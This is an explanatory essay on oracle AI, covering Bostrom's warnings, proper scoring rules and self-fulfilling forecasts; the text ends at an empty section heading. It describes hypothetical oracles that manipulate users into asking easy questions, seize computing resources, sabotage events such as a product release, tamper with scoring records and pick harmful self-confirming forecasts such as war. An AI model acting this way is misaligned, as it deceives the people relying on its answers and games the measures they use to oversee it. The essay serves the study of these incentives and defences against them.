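# Oracle AI and the incentive to make the world predictable: Bostrom's argument and the reply from myopic training

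## What an oracle is and what Bostrom warned of

In writing on AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that affects the world only by answering questions. It does not operate machinery or spend money itself. People who worry about very capable AI have discussed oracles for about twenty years, because they expect a system that only informs human decisions to be easier to keep safe than one that carries them out.

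Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who worked at the University of Oxford, was an early proponent of oracle AI, but he also gave reasons to doubt that restricting a system to answering questions makes it safe. One reason is that a forecaster's record improves when the forecaster gets better or when the things to be forecast get easier. An oracle that aimed at a good record would therefore have a reason to use its answers, or any other influence it had, to make the world more predictable. Here, steering means influencing events or future questions so that one's answers score better. The reply is that designers could build an oracle that counts only the accuracy of its present answer, and that such an oracle would have no reason to do most steering.

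Limited oracles already exist. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes a pocket calculator as a very narrow oracle for arithmetic and an internet search engine as a very partial one for general knowledge. He is concerned with oracles that could answer questions in any field far better than people can.

### Grading a forecast

Building an accurate system requires a way to measure accuracy. For a yes-or-no question, the oracle states a probability p that the event will happen. Once the outcome is known, a formula called a scoring rule turns p and the outcome into a grade.

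The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the oracle gave to what in fact happened:

score = ln p if the event happens, and ln(1 − p) if it does not.

The best possible score is 0, which a forecaster gets by giving the correct answer a probability of 1, and every other score is negative. A forecast of 70% scores −0.36 if the event happens and −1.20 if it does not. The penalty grows without limit as the forecaster gets closer to certain of a wrong answer. Developers use the same quantity, with the sign reversed, when they train language models to predict the next word of a text.

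The quadratic loss, which weather forecasters know as the Brier score, is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome. With x equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not,

loss = (p − x)².

Lower scores are better here. The 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, and the highest possible score is 1.

Both rules are proper. A scoring rule is proper if, when the forecast cannot affect the outcome, reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score. To see why the quadratic loss qualifies, suppose the forecaster believes that the event has probability q and considers reporting p. The expected loss is

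q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the term (p − q)² depends on the report, and it is zero when p = q. The expected logarithmic score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope in p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = q, where the score is highest. A forecaster who believes 70% and reports 70% has an expected score of −0.61. Reporting 90% lowers it to −0.76, and reporting 50% lowers it to −0.69.

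Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. If the loss were the absolute difference between p and x, the forecaster who believes the probability is 70% would expect to lose 0.42 by reporting 70% and only 0.30 by reporting 100%, so the rule would reward exaggeration.

The proof for both rules assumes that the forecaster chooses p but cannot affect q, and so cannot affect the leftover term q(1 − q). An oracle may be able to affect q if people read its answers and act on them, and then the proof no longer applies.

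### Training, use and the episode

Developers usually train modern AI systems rather than writing in a formula like these as the system's purpose. They repeatedly give the system example questions, compute the score, and let an algorithm adjust the system's internal numbers in whichever direction would have raised the score. People then ask the finished system new questions and act on its answers, often without any scoring.

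The training objective is the quantity that training improves. The learned goal is whatever the trained system actually pursues, and it can differ from the training objective. Training for accuracy might produce a system that aims at accuracy, one that aims at something that merely accompanied accuracy in the training examples, or one that computes answers without aiming at anything. Bostrom writes mostly of a "final goal" that programmers give the machine. His warnings about accuracy therefore concern an oracle that has accuracy as its goal, however it acquired that goal. Whether training would produce such an oracle is a separate question.

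An episode is the stretch of activity over which a system's scores add up. Here, unless stated otherwise, it is one question and its resolution. A system is myopic if it gives no weight to anything beyond the current step or episode; in this section, the word always refers to the episode. A system is consequence-blind if it chooses its answer without considering any of that answer's effects, including the effect on the event it is predicting.

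### From a mailing list to a book

Bostrom seems to have coined the name. The *Oracle AI* wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, credits him with it, and by December 2005 people were already arguing about "his" oracle on SL4, a mailing list about the prospects of advanced AI. One participant, Michael Wilson, had called the oracle Bostrom's preferred option. Wilson thought it was easier to build than the alternatives but still tremendously dangerous, because anyone who asked it for a plan of action would be letting it optimise reality through them. Bostrom (2005), in *Re: Passive AI*, replied that "preferred option" might be too strong, since he had no settled opinion, but he then made a case for the oracle.

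The case for an oracle rested on how hard it is to write down a goal. A rival proposal was to have an AI remake the world in accordance with humanity's "extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they had thought about it long and hard. Bostrom suspected that a question-answering goal would be easier to specify. In his sketch, the oracle would find the most accurate answer it could within five seconds, using only specified circuits and sources of information, and deliver it as a ten-page print-out. Bostrom wrote that such limits have to prevent "the risk of turning the universe into computronium", meaning matter arranged in the best way for computing. He counted this among "rather crude failure modes" and left open whether anyone could write safe rules against it.

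People might ask the oracle for drugs to cure cancer, advice on building more ambitious AI, or a forecast of what would happen if they took various actions. The other dangers Bostrom discussed in the message came from the people asking. A terrorist might ask for the best way to destroy the world, so someone would have to restrict the right to ask questions. Bostrom did not mention in the message that an oracle might manipulate its users or arrange events to fit its forecasts, although that later worry applies to forecasts of what an action would lead to.

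Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) gave a fuller treatment in *Thinking inside the box*, published in the journal *Minds and Machines*. They define an Oracle AI as one that does not act in the world except by answering questions, and conclude that it might be safer than unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. Much of the paper is about control, but they also argue that an oracle might seize resources in order to answer better. More processors permit longer calculations, and more instruments and records permit better-informed ones, so an oracle that valued a correct answer above everything else would value control over hardware as a means to answering a hard question. Bostrom's five-second limit of 2005 already addressed this problem, and the 2012 paper adds proposals about resetting the oracle and about the rate at which it discounts later rewards.

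In chapter 8 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom generalises the point under the name "infrastructure profusion", in which a machine converts whatever it can reach into equipment for serving its goal and destroys everything of human value as a side effect. One of his two examples is close to an oracle. Programmers give an AI the goal of evaluating the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture that bears on the distribution of prime numbers. The proof or disproof would be harmless in itself, but to find it the AI turns the solar system, including the atoms of the people who wanted the answer, into computing hardware.

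Bostrom argues that a machine with a finite task, such as settling one conjecture, would not necessarily stop once it had found the answer. His example is a factory AI whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. A machine that reasons from evidence never assigns exactly zero probability to having miscounted. So it counts again, inspects every clip again, and builds more computers to check its own thinking, because each step slightly raises its chance of success and its goal gives it no reason to limit the effort. An oracle that is 99.99% sure of an answer is in the same position. Letting the machine stop searching at the first plan with a 95% chance of success doesn't reliably help, because the first plan it finds could be an equally all-out one, which also meets the threshold.

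Bostrom's argument depends on demanding conditions. He assumes a superintelligence that maximises expected utility, has no penalty in its goal for wide-ranging effects, and holds a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that nobody can stop it. An oracle that lacks this lead and can only print text would have to get its extra hardware through the people who read that text, which is one reason manipulation matters so much in the later discussion.

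Bostrom comes closest to the argument about predictability in chapter 9, where he considers giving an AI deliberately modest goals. He writes that it would be unsafe simply to give an oracle the final goal of answering any question as accurately as possible. He refers back to the Riemann case and adds, in parentheses, that such a goal would give the AI an incentive to act "to ensure that it is asked easy questions". Chapter 10 returns to this problem. An oracle that maximises its accuracy across all the questions it will ever receive has a reason to manipulate people into asking easier ones. For example, its average accuracy would rise if its users asked fewer questions like what oil will cost next year and more like whether the sun will rise tomorrow.

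Bostrom's remedy in chapter 10 is to give the oracle the goal of answering a single question, loaded into its memory beforehand, and terminating as soon as it has delivered the answer. To ask another question, the operators reset the machine and run the same program again. He combines this with a version of his 2005 limits, which would restrict the oracle to a stored snapshot of the internet and a fixed number of computational steps. He is not confident in the wording of such limits, because a term like "designated resources" might no longer mean what the designers intended if the machine revised its basic picture of the physical world, as chemists did when they gave up phlogiston.

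In Chapter 10, Bostrom also warns of a different kind of manipulation, in which the oracle slants its answers to promote a "hidden agenda" of its own. He thinks a few bits of communication might be enough. That oracle sacrifices truth to a goal other than accuracy, whereas an oracle that tries to get easy questions has exactly the goal its designers chose, and every answer it gives might be true.

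### Whether an oracle needs a goal

All of this assumes that an oracle has a goal. *Superintelligence 15*, notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, quotes an older reply by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, to the common objection that an oracle needs no goal because it just answers questions. Yudkowsky argued that an AI needs goals to decide how to think, which information to gather and which of the endless possible responses to choose. In his view, telling someone the time seems like an act without a goal only because we overlook the work behind it, including buying a watch and learning to turn one's head. Bostrom makes a related argument that a spreadsheet does what its programmers specified in advance, but a system able to answer questions in any field would have to find its own way to meet whatever criterion of success they gave it.

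These replies establish that a good oracle must search hard for something, but not that it searches among answers for the one with the most convenient effects. The forum thread *How (and why) would an AI develop a desire to escape from the box?* contains both positions. One comment describes an AI whose prediction about a person is 90% reliable but would be 100% reliable if the AI could escape and kill the person. In reply, another commenter argues that a system which only draws predictions from its knowledge differs in design from one which plans. According to this reply, a system without a planning module does not spontaneously develop one, so it computes its predictions without optimising over them. A further comment lists questions in response, including whether the AI's model of the world includes its own possible outputs and people's reactions to them. Its writer thinks that manipulation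 obviously follows if enough of the answers are yes.

How much a system understands about people does not determine how it selects its answers. It could model how readers would react to each possible answer and still report the one it calculates to be most probable, without ranking the answers by how those reactions would affect its score. The disagreement is therefore about whether the system's method of selecting an answer is consequence-blind.

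### Whose argument it is

Bostrom's passages on oracles in chapters 9 and 10 concern computing resources, easier questions and hidden agendas. In them he does not discuss an oracle making events themselves easier to forecast, for example by killing somebody to make a forecast about them certain. Later writers stated this incentive explicitly and in general terms. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, a forum post written when language models had revived interest in the subject, argues that an oracle scored on the accuracy of its predictions has a reason to influence events through its answers, and so to "make the world more predictable". The post focuses on self-fulfilling predictions, which come true because somebody made them.

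Crediting Bostrom with the whole argument is therefore only partly right. His Riemann example, probably the most vivid thing he wrote on the subject, doesn't illustrate it. Extra hardware would make the oracle a better forecaster, but no change to the world can make a mathematical conjecture easier, since its truth doesn't depend on anything that happens. His remark about easy questions does belong to the argument, because easier questions would improve an oracle's record without improving its skill.

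Bostrom's rule of terminating an oracle after one question removes its incentive to seek easier questions, because those help it only if its later answers count. The rule does not remove the closely related incentive to make events easier to predict, since that can raise the oracle's score on the question it is already answering.

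## How steering the world raises a forecaster's score

A forecaster who knows the exact probability q of an event and reports it honestly still expects some loss, because the outcome is uncertain. Under the quadratic loss, this is the leftover term q(1 − q). Under the logarithmic loss, which is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed, the honest forecaster expects to lose

H(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q).

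Information theorists call this quantity the entropy of the event, a measure of how uncertain the event is. A forecaster who already knows q cannot reduce either remainder by forecasting better, but both shrink if the event becomes more certain.

If a company has a 60% chance of releasing a planned product by the end of June, an honest forecaster expects a logarithmic loss of 0.673 and a quadratic loss of 0.24. If something raises the chance to 95% and the forecaster reports the new figure, the expected losses drop to 0.199 and 0.0475. The expected quadratic loss falls by about four fifths, although the forecaster has become no better at forecasting.

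Both formulas give the same value for q and for 1 − q, so the forecaster would score equally well if the release became 95% certain to fail. An accuracy score doesn't depend on whether the likely outcome is a success or a failure, a treaty or a war. The direction of any steering would depend on which outcome was easier to bring about.

Steering also helps a forecaster's score much more when it makes an event nearly certain than when it slightly shifts an even chance. Raising a 90% chance to 99% lowers the expected logarithmic loss by 0.27, while raising an even chance to 60% lowers it by only 0.02. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* uses this kind of reasoning to conclude that, since life is fairly chaotic, the most predictable worlds may be ones in which all humans are dead or under the control of a malign superintelligence.

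Other strictly proper scoring rules have the same problem. A rule is strictly proper if reporting the true belief is the only way to get the best expected score. For any fixed report, the expected score plotted against q is a straight line, and an honest forecaster is always on the highest of these lines. The honest forecaster's expected score therefore follows a curve that bends upwards. Since this curve can't be flat, some probabilities always give a higher expected score than others. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models an expert whose predictions can influence the world and finds, in theory and in numerical results, that proper rules can reward manipulation. It also constructs a simple class of rules that avoids the problem in its model.

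The forecaster could get the same improvement by learning more. Suppose reading the company's internal schedule would leave her 95% confident of the release in 61% of cases and 5% confident in the other 39%. Her expected losses would again be 0.199 and 0.0475, but the release would be exactly as likely as before. Someone who saw only her average scores could not tell whether she had read the schedule or interfered with the release.

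### Five channels

A forecaster can raise its score without forecasting more skilfully from the same evidence in five ways.

The oracle can change the event it predicts just by giving an answer that people act on. If suppliers and staff trust the oracle, a forecast of 95% may persuade them to commit to the June date, and one of 5% may persuade them to give up on it.

Answers can also change which questions come later, or how hard they are. In *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* (2019), Steven Byrnes, a writer on AI safety, describes how developers might set this up on purpose. They ask a system to name a promising material for solar cells, then have it predict journal articles about whatever it names. If papers on one mineral are clear and papers on another are nonsense, the system might name the mineral with the clear papers. In a stranger example, a system that has to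 complete a sentence about a new European law writes instead that it is trapped in a graphics processor and needs an input of zeros. That is a terrible prediction of the sentence, but if somebody supplies the zeros, the long run of them is very easy to predict.

A system might act after answering to make its answer true. If it has forecast that the release will slip, it could delete a file the engineers need. An oracle in the strict sense could not do this, but a real one might be able to affect more than its designers intended. Byrnes imagines a system whose memory chips emit radio signals when it thinks about a certain type of zebra, and those signals eventually change the system's inputs.

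Bostrom's Riemann example illustrates one channel, gathering resources or information. Scoring rules are often meant to encourage this in moderation. *Incentive contracts and strictly proper scoring rules* starts from the fact that strictly proper rules reward expertise as well as honesty, and describes when a client can use one as a contract that makes an expert gather the right amount of information. The client needs to know a good deal about the expert's costs. With an oracle, the danger comes from gathering without limit or in ways that damage what people value.

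Finally, the system can interfere with the scoring. It might persuade whoever judges the question to count a small trial as a release, or alter the stored record of what happened. Unlike altering events, this works even on questions with fixed answers, such as whether a mathematical conjecture is true.

Writers on the subject often group several of these together. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists both manipulating users into asking easy questions and changing the world to make questions about it easier to answer among the problems with oracles. For the latter it quotes the maxim "All processes that are unstable we shall control." The distinction matters because a remedy for one may not fix the other, as with Bostrom's rule of ending the program after one question.

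### Many easy questions, or none

How an oracle would want to influence later questions depends on how its developers combine its scores. Suppose they score each answer as 1 minus its quadratic loss and add up the scores. The oracle then scores an average of 0.76 on a question about an event with a 60% chance, and 0.95 if the chance is 95%. Every question adds to the total, so an oracle that maximises the total gains most from an endless supply of easy questions. In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Yudkowsky imagined the extreme case, a "universe tiled with tiny users asking tiny questions" and receiving quick answers that take little computing power.

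Suppose the developers add up the losses instead, and the oracle minimises the total. For a fixed list of questions this makes no difference, because the two totals always move together. If the oracle can affect how many questions people ask, however, the incentive reverses. Each easy question now adds 0.0475 to the total, so a hundred of them add about as much as twenty questions at 60%. The lowest possible total is zero, and the surest way to reach it is to receive no questions, whether because the users have lost interest or because there are no users left. A total of logarithmic scores has the same effect, since a logarithmic score is never above zero.

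Averaging the loss over questions removes the direct reward for having more or fewer of them, but an oracle still scores better when a larger share of them are easy. An oracle that gets equal numbers of 60% and 95% questions has an average expected loss of 0.144, which falls to 0.0475 if people stop asking the harder ones. Bostrom's example of oil prices and sunrises involves the same kind of shift toward easier questions.

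### Conditions for steering

Every forecaster would score better in a more predictable world, yet most forecasters do nothing to bring one about. For a system to steer deliberately, four conditions must all hold:

- There is a path of influence from something the system does to the event, the later questions or the scoring.
- The system has a model of that path, good enough to show that different answers would have different effects.
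- Its goal counts the effect, so that it prefers an answer partly because of what the answer will bring about.
- It has enough skill to find an answer, or some other act, that works.

A weather forecaster has no path for influencing the weather, because forecasts don't affect it. A columnist who doesn't realise how many investors follow her advice lacks a model of her own influence. A pollster may know that a published poll can swing an election and still report the honest figure, because he doesn't treat the swing as a reason for choosing a number.

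The skill condition matters because an exaggerated forecast can worsen the oracle's score if its influence on the outcome is weak. Suppose that an honest forecast of 60% would leave the chance of the product's release at 60%, and that the oracle considers announcing 95% instead. If the announcement raises the true chance only to 70%, the expected quadratic loss is 0.27, worse than the 0.24 for honesty, because the forecast now overstates the chance. The announcement lowers the expected loss only if it raises the true chance above about 74%, or above about 79% under the logarithmic loss.

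These are conditions for deliberate steering, but something similar can happen without it. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, gives the example of a person who often asks a predictor what he will do and tends to follow its forecasts. His behaviour becomes a little more regular, the predictor learns the new pattern, especially the forecasts that work best as suggestions, and his behaviour becomes more regular still. Neither is looking for a self-fulfilling forecast, but together they may settle on one. Whether training rewards such drift is a separate question from whether the finished system plans it.

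### People who can affect what they forecast

When the forecaster is a person, money can be the motive for changing the outcome. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a given event happens, so the price serves as a forecast. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, point out that a market on whether there will be a terrorist attack could encourage terrorism. A company's internal market on whether its product will be released could likewise encourage sabotage, because an employee who has bet against the release makes money if it fails and may be able to make it fail.

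Shi and colleagues call a mechanism principal-aligned if it gives nobody a reason to act against the principal's preferences about the outcome, where the principal is whoever runs the mechanism. They characterise all the proper scoring rules that have this property.

A small example shows how a rule can be both honest and aligned. Let the company charge a forecaster the quadratic loss but pay a bonus of 1 if the product comes out. With x equal to 1 for a release and 0 otherwise, the payment is

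x − (p − x)².

The bonus does not depend on the report, so honest reporting is still best, and an honest forecaster has an expected score of q − q(1 − q) = q². This is 0.36 when the release has a 60% chance, 0.90 at 95%, and almost zero at 5%. Sabotage no longer raises the expected score, but the forecaster still has a reason to make the release more likely, as the company wants.

Shi and colleagues show that, with n forecasters, a principal-aligned mechanism must in the worst case pay roughly n times as much as one that isn't principal-aligned. This is probably because, as in the bonus example, everyone who might sabotage the release needs a stake in its success. They get a similar result when they allow for uncertainty about what the principal wants and for limits on what the forecasters can do.

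The expense of a bonus hardly matters for an oracle, because developers can award as many points as they like for free. Choosing the bonus is harder, because someone would have to specify which outcomes are good across every subject the oracle might forecast. Bostrom's case for oracles in 2005 rested on the hope that an oracle's goal would be simpler to write down.

Influence is less of a threat when it takes effort. Di, Dimitrov and He analyse a market in which two traders can both affect the event, for example by working hard on a project or by loafing. They find that when the difference in effort between these actions lies within a certain range, honest trading remains the best policy whatever the market's initial estimate. An oracle that steers through its answers faces no such difference, because printing 95% takes no more effort than printing 60%.

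### Testing for the incentive with a diagram

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) offers a general way to check whether a set-up contains an incentive to steer. It uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what. One point stands for the system's decision, another for its utility (here, the score), and the rest for other relevant factors. Arrows into the decision show what the system can observe before it decides.

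Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts and earns utility when the user clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions. The designers want the system to match posts to the user's interests, but they don't want it to use polarising content to make him click "more predictably". To isolate the unwanted influence, Everitt and colleagues consider how often the user would click on an ordinary post if a different post had already changed his opinions. If the changed opinions would make him click more, the system can gain utility by influencing them. They call this an instrumental control incentive.

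On the diagram, such an incentive requires an unbroken chain of arrows from the decision, through the variable in question, to the utility. Without the chain, the system cannot gain anything through that variable. With it, an incentive is possible, and the strength of the various effects settles whether there is one. A forecaster whose answers have no influence on the event has this diagram:

answer → score ← event

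The event affects the score, but no arrow leads from the answer to the event. Once people read the answer and act on it, the diagram gains a second route:

answer → readers → event → score

The oracle can now raise its score by changing the event or the readers. Removing any causal link in this chain removes the incentive that depends on it.

An agent has an incentive to control an event, in this sense, only if its decision can influence that event. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) discusses an older measure, the value of control, which is the most that a decision-maker should pay "a hypothetical wizard" to control an uncertain variable. A weather forecaster with a bonus for accuracy might pay a lot to settle whether it will rain tomorrow, but she can't control the weather, so this measure does not help to predict what she will do. *The Incentives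 that Shape Behaviour* (2020) criticises an earlier definition by Everitt and colleagues for overstating incentives in the same way, by including events that the agent could not feasibly bring about. The later definition excludes events that the decision cannot influence.

The diagrams also distinguish learning about a variable from steering it. A variable has value of information if the system could score better by observing it before deciding. Everitt and colleagues apply the term only to variables that the decision does not affect. The company's schedule has value of information for a forecaster who reads it without influencing it.

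The method checks the path of influence, but it describes the best possible policy for a stated utility, so it assumes that the system pursues that utility and does so well. A trained system might have learned some other goal. The analysis also covers a single decision, so studying an effect on later questions requires fixing in advance how the system will answer them.

### Whether a predictor would count its own effects

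In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky argues that an oracle needs a goal and concludes that a powerful question-answerer must already be a powerful optimiser. The goal of answering leads to further goals, such as finding efficient methods, acquiring information and improving the system's own code. He also doubts that designers could simply forbid the system from affecting the world except through its answers, because even a spinning hard drive makes tiny movements, which can grow into large effects in a chaotic world.

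The further goals he lists are all ways of becoming better at answering, so they support the worry about resources much more directly than the worry about steering. Yudkowsky does ask whether an oracle would think about the consequences of answering, but he is partly worried that it would not care about them as people do, and so might not warn anyone that something of value would be lost. An oracle that ignored consequences would not steer the world to improve its score, but it could fail to give that warning.

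Maxwell (2019) argues in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* that machine-learning systems do not treat themselves as special by default. He was replying to Demski's story about a prediction machine called the Predict-O-Matic. In Maxwell's view, the machine's model of the world might include a Predict-O-Matic that makes accurate predictions, but the machine would treat it like any other object. If a forecast depended on what that object would predict next, the machine might try to simulate it, which would require a simulation within the simulation, and either run forever or fall back on a rough approximation.

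Maxwell contrasts this with a stock analyst who thinks a company's shares are overpriced and will remain so for a month. Before publishing, the analyst realises that his column would make investors sell, which would prove him wrong. He drops it and looks for a column that will still be true once people have read it. Maxwell argues that this check and the search that follows are work that ordinary prediction does not include.

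Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, objected in the comments that training favours simple models. A predictor that had learned about itself would store the same information twice, once in the machinery that makes its predictions and once in its picture of the world. Using the same machinery for both would be simpler, and the system would then identify itself with the thing it was modelling. Maxwell replied that a system does not automatically understand its own workings, just as people do not understand neuroscience because they have brains, and the two did not reach agreement.

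Byrnes had made a similar proposal a few months earlier in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019). He wanted a system that builds a picture of the world with no concept of "me" in it. The picture might include an AI project on a supercomputer in Mexico, drawn from news reports, without identifying that project as the system itself. In the discussion he explained that deliberate influence requires both self-knowledge and knowledge of what one's outputs cause, and that he hoped to remove the self-knowledge. One commenter agreed that such an oracle would probably be safe from this kind of problem but said that nobody knew how to build one. Another preferred to remove information about the system's effects from its data, but doubted that this would work either. He had worked for an advertising company that anonymised its customer records to the legal standard and later found that it could still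 narrow any customer down to about three people.

Keeping a predictor ignorant of itself might not stop it from steering the world. A commenter on Maxwell's post imagined a predictor that believes a metal box on the user's desk always makes whichever self-fulfilling forecast leads to the most paperclips. The predictor is that box but doesn't know it. When asked about an event that depends on what the box will say, it works out which forecast the box would make and gives that forecast because it is accurate. Byrnes had considered the general possibility that an oracle might wrongly expect itself to be manipulative, and dismissed it as a bizarrely specific mistake. That seems right for any particular false belief of this kind, but a system that has read years of public argument about manipulative oracles might still come to hold one.

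Byrnes soon became less confident. His *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* (August 2019) argues that a rule limiting advanced AI to oracles would be easier to enforce than the alternatives, but it assumes somebody can build a safe oracle. In his post on manipulative predictions from the same month, he thought a predictor might steer after all if its outputs affected its later inputs. A reader objected that the solar-cell example was illogical, because a system that expects an article about a given mineral should not think the mineral less likely just because such articles are confusing. Byrnes accepted the logic but thought a system relying on rough shortcuts might make the mistake anyway. In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021), he wrote that the original proposal was not "a great post".

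Maxwell and Byrnes make it plausible that a system could predict the world very well without treating its own answers as a means of changing it, but they do not show that training would produce such a system. Maxwell's case also depends on the kind of training. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, pointed out that if developers adjust a predictor according to how its real-world forecasts turn out, they favour versions whose forecasts come true, for whatever reason. Maxwell replied that he had been thinking of training on fixed examples, which the predictor's answers cannot affect.

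## When an answer makes itself true

An oracle can affect an event just by forecasting it. Let f(p) be the probability that the event happens once people have read the forecast p and reacted to it. For rain, f is flat, because the chance of rain is the same whatever the forecast. For the company's product launch, f slopes upwards if suppliers and staff trust the oracle. For a traffic jam, f probably slopes downwards, because drivers who expect a jam choose another road.

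A forecast p is a fixed point, or self-fulfilling, if

f(p) = p.

A forecast is a fixed point if it matches the probability that holds after people have seen it. The sociologist Robert Merton coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 for something narrower, a belief that starts out false and comes true because people act on it. A forecast can be a fixed point without changing anything. Forecasts don't affect the rain, so if the chance of rain is 60%, a forecast of 60% is the only fixed point.

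If a forecaster knows how people will react to her forecast, the only figures she can honestly publish are fixed points, meaning figures that turn out correct after people have read them and reacted. She would know that any other figure was going to be wrong.

### Whether an honest forecast exists

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) showed in *The Predictability of Social Events* that, under fairly mild conditions, a correct public forecast exists even when the public reacts to it. Social scientists had worried that there might be none, because a forecaster who allows for the public's reaction has to change her forecast, the public then reacts to the new one, and so on without end. Herbert Simon published a similar proof about election polls in the same year.

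For a single event, the gap f(p) − p cannot be negative at p = 0, because no probability is below zero, and it cannot be positive at p = 1, because no probability is above one. If f is continuous, meaning that it has no sudden jumps, the gap must be zero for some p from 0 to 1, and any forecast where the gap is zero is a fixed point. For several linked quantities, such as prices, both papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result in topology that extends the same idea to many dimensions. Bounded quantities and continuous reactions are sufficient, as Palacio-Vera (2023) explains in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*.

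A correct forecast may not exist if the chance of a release jumps abruptly as the forecast changes. Suppose the company's managers relax whenever the forecast is 50% or more, which cuts the chance of a release to 20%, and panic at anything lower, which raises it to 80%. No forecast is then correct, and the closest the oracle can get is 50%, which is 30 points too high. If the managers' response changed smoothly but very fast between 49.9% and 50.1%, a fixed point would exist, but a forecaster who missed it by a tenth of a point would still be wrong by about 30 points.

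The theorem also doesn't locate the fixed point. Palacio-Vera objects that finding it requires knowing how everyone will react to the forecast, including how far they believe it, which forecasters may never know. He cites Rothschild's 1964 extension to farm prices, in which the price settles down if the public forecast is perfect but otherwise never reaches equilibrium. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct forecast may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg himself later claimed only, in *Predictability and Reflexivity* (1986), that at least one correct prediction "conceptually" exists in most cases where public forecasts defeat themselves.

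In Palacio-Vera's own model, whether a correct public forecast is possible depends largely on whether people copy one another. Actors he calls hermits do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a jam, while trackers do the same as everyone else, like depositors in a bank run. With enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people believe her. Among trackers who fully believe the forecaster, a correct public forecast is possible even when a correct private one isn't, because her announcement determines what they all do.

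### Choosing between honest forecasts

When an outcome tracks the forecast, there can be several fixed points, meaning forecasts that become accurate once they are given. Suppose an oracle forecasts whether two countries will go to war within a year. A forecast of 80% would lead both governments to mobilise, making the chance of war 80%, while a forecast of 30% would keep them negotiating, making the chance 30%. Either forecast would be honest, so instructing the oracle to be honest does not determine which one it gives.

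The expected logarithmic loss is 0.500 for the 80% forecast and 0.611 for the 30% forecast. An oracle that minimises its expected loss and considers only these two answers will therefore forecast an 80% chance of war, although war is much worse for people than peace.

A continuous curve that crosses the line f(p) = p at 30% and 80% will usually cross it somewhere in between too. If it crosses at 55%, the loss there is 0.688, the highest of the three. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove that under any strictly proper rule, a fixed point that lies between others never has the best score. One of the outermost fixed points always does better because the curve of honest scores bends upwards.

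Their main example is a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. With p as the forecast chance of a run, they take

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

which has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. The quadratic and logarithmic rules treat p and 1 − p alike, so an honest forecast of 10% scores exactly as well as an honest forecast of 90%. An oracle that always reported a fixed point and otherwise cared only about its score would be indifferent between a probably safe bank and a probably ruined one.

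One precaution is to consult an oracle only where there is a single fixed point and people would be content with it. Checking this requires knowing a good deal about f, and Palacio-Vera thinks forecasters may lack that knowledge.

### How far a self-confirming forecast can go

A unique fixed point can still have a disastrous outcome. Stuart Armstrong gives an example in *Predicting perverse donors*. A rich donor has written a charity a cheque for £1,000,000 but, before handing it over, asks the charity to predict the gift. For any prediction above £0, the donor will tear up the cheque and give £1 less than predicted. The only accurate prediction is £0, which leaves the charity with nothing. If the donor instead gives £1 more than predicted, up to a limit of £2,000,000, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000.

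Neither answer depends on the size of the original cheque or the size of the donor's adjustment, which could be a penny. If the donor could also impose fines, the accurate prediction would fall below zero to the largest fine allowed. Armstrong concludes that a self-confirming prediction need not, in principle, have any connection to what would have happened without one.

The donor is an extreme case of a more common sensitivity to small changes. If f is a straight line, f(p) = a + bp, with a slope b below 1, its fixed point is a/(1 − b). A small change in a moves the fixed point by 1/(1 − b) times as much. This multiplier is 1.33 for a slope of 0.25 but 20 for a slope of 0.95, so a one-point change in people's attitude can shift the honest forecast by 20 points. The donor's slope is 1, and only the limits of the range stop the prediction from moving indefinitely.

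Requiring less precision does not restore the connection between a correct prediction and the original cheque. If any prediction within £1 of the truth counts as correct, every amount from £0 to £2,000,000 qualifies, whatever the original cheque was worth.

Armstrong does not think real donors behave like this, because they have limited money and usually decide for reasons that have little to do with forecasts. He also thinks that self-fulfilling predictions in politics tend to occur when the outcome was already in the balance. He worries more about forecasts that suggest a new course of action. For example, the owner of a company that makes $100,000 a year asks an AI to forecast next year's profit. If it answers zero, the owner assumes that it has foreseen some fatal problem and closes the business, so it makes no profit. If it answers $10,000,000, he looks for the one risky project that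 could earn that much and puts everything into it.

The most exotic forecast he considers is a profit of £192,116,518,914.20. The digits can be split into 19, 21, 16, 5, 18, 9, 14 and 20, which spell SUPERINT when converted to letters of the alphabet. The owner takes this as advice to build a superintelligence, which then earns him exactly that sum. The AI could give this forecast without having the goal of creating a superintelligence, as long as it found that announcing the number would make it come true.

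Whether an oracle would find such a number depends on how it searches. A reader objected that a simple predictor trained on past data would not produce one, since nothing in the data resembles it. Armstrong agreed that a system with a long record of ordinary stock-market forecasts is unlikely to suddenly make a manipulative one. But he feared it would gradually learn to make them, since even ordinary forecasts change behaviour a little and some confirm themselves better than others. This is plausible for a system that keeps learning from its published forecasts, but his examples show only that extreme self-confirming forecasts could exist, not that a trained system would find them.

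### Why the best-scoring forecast is usually dishonest

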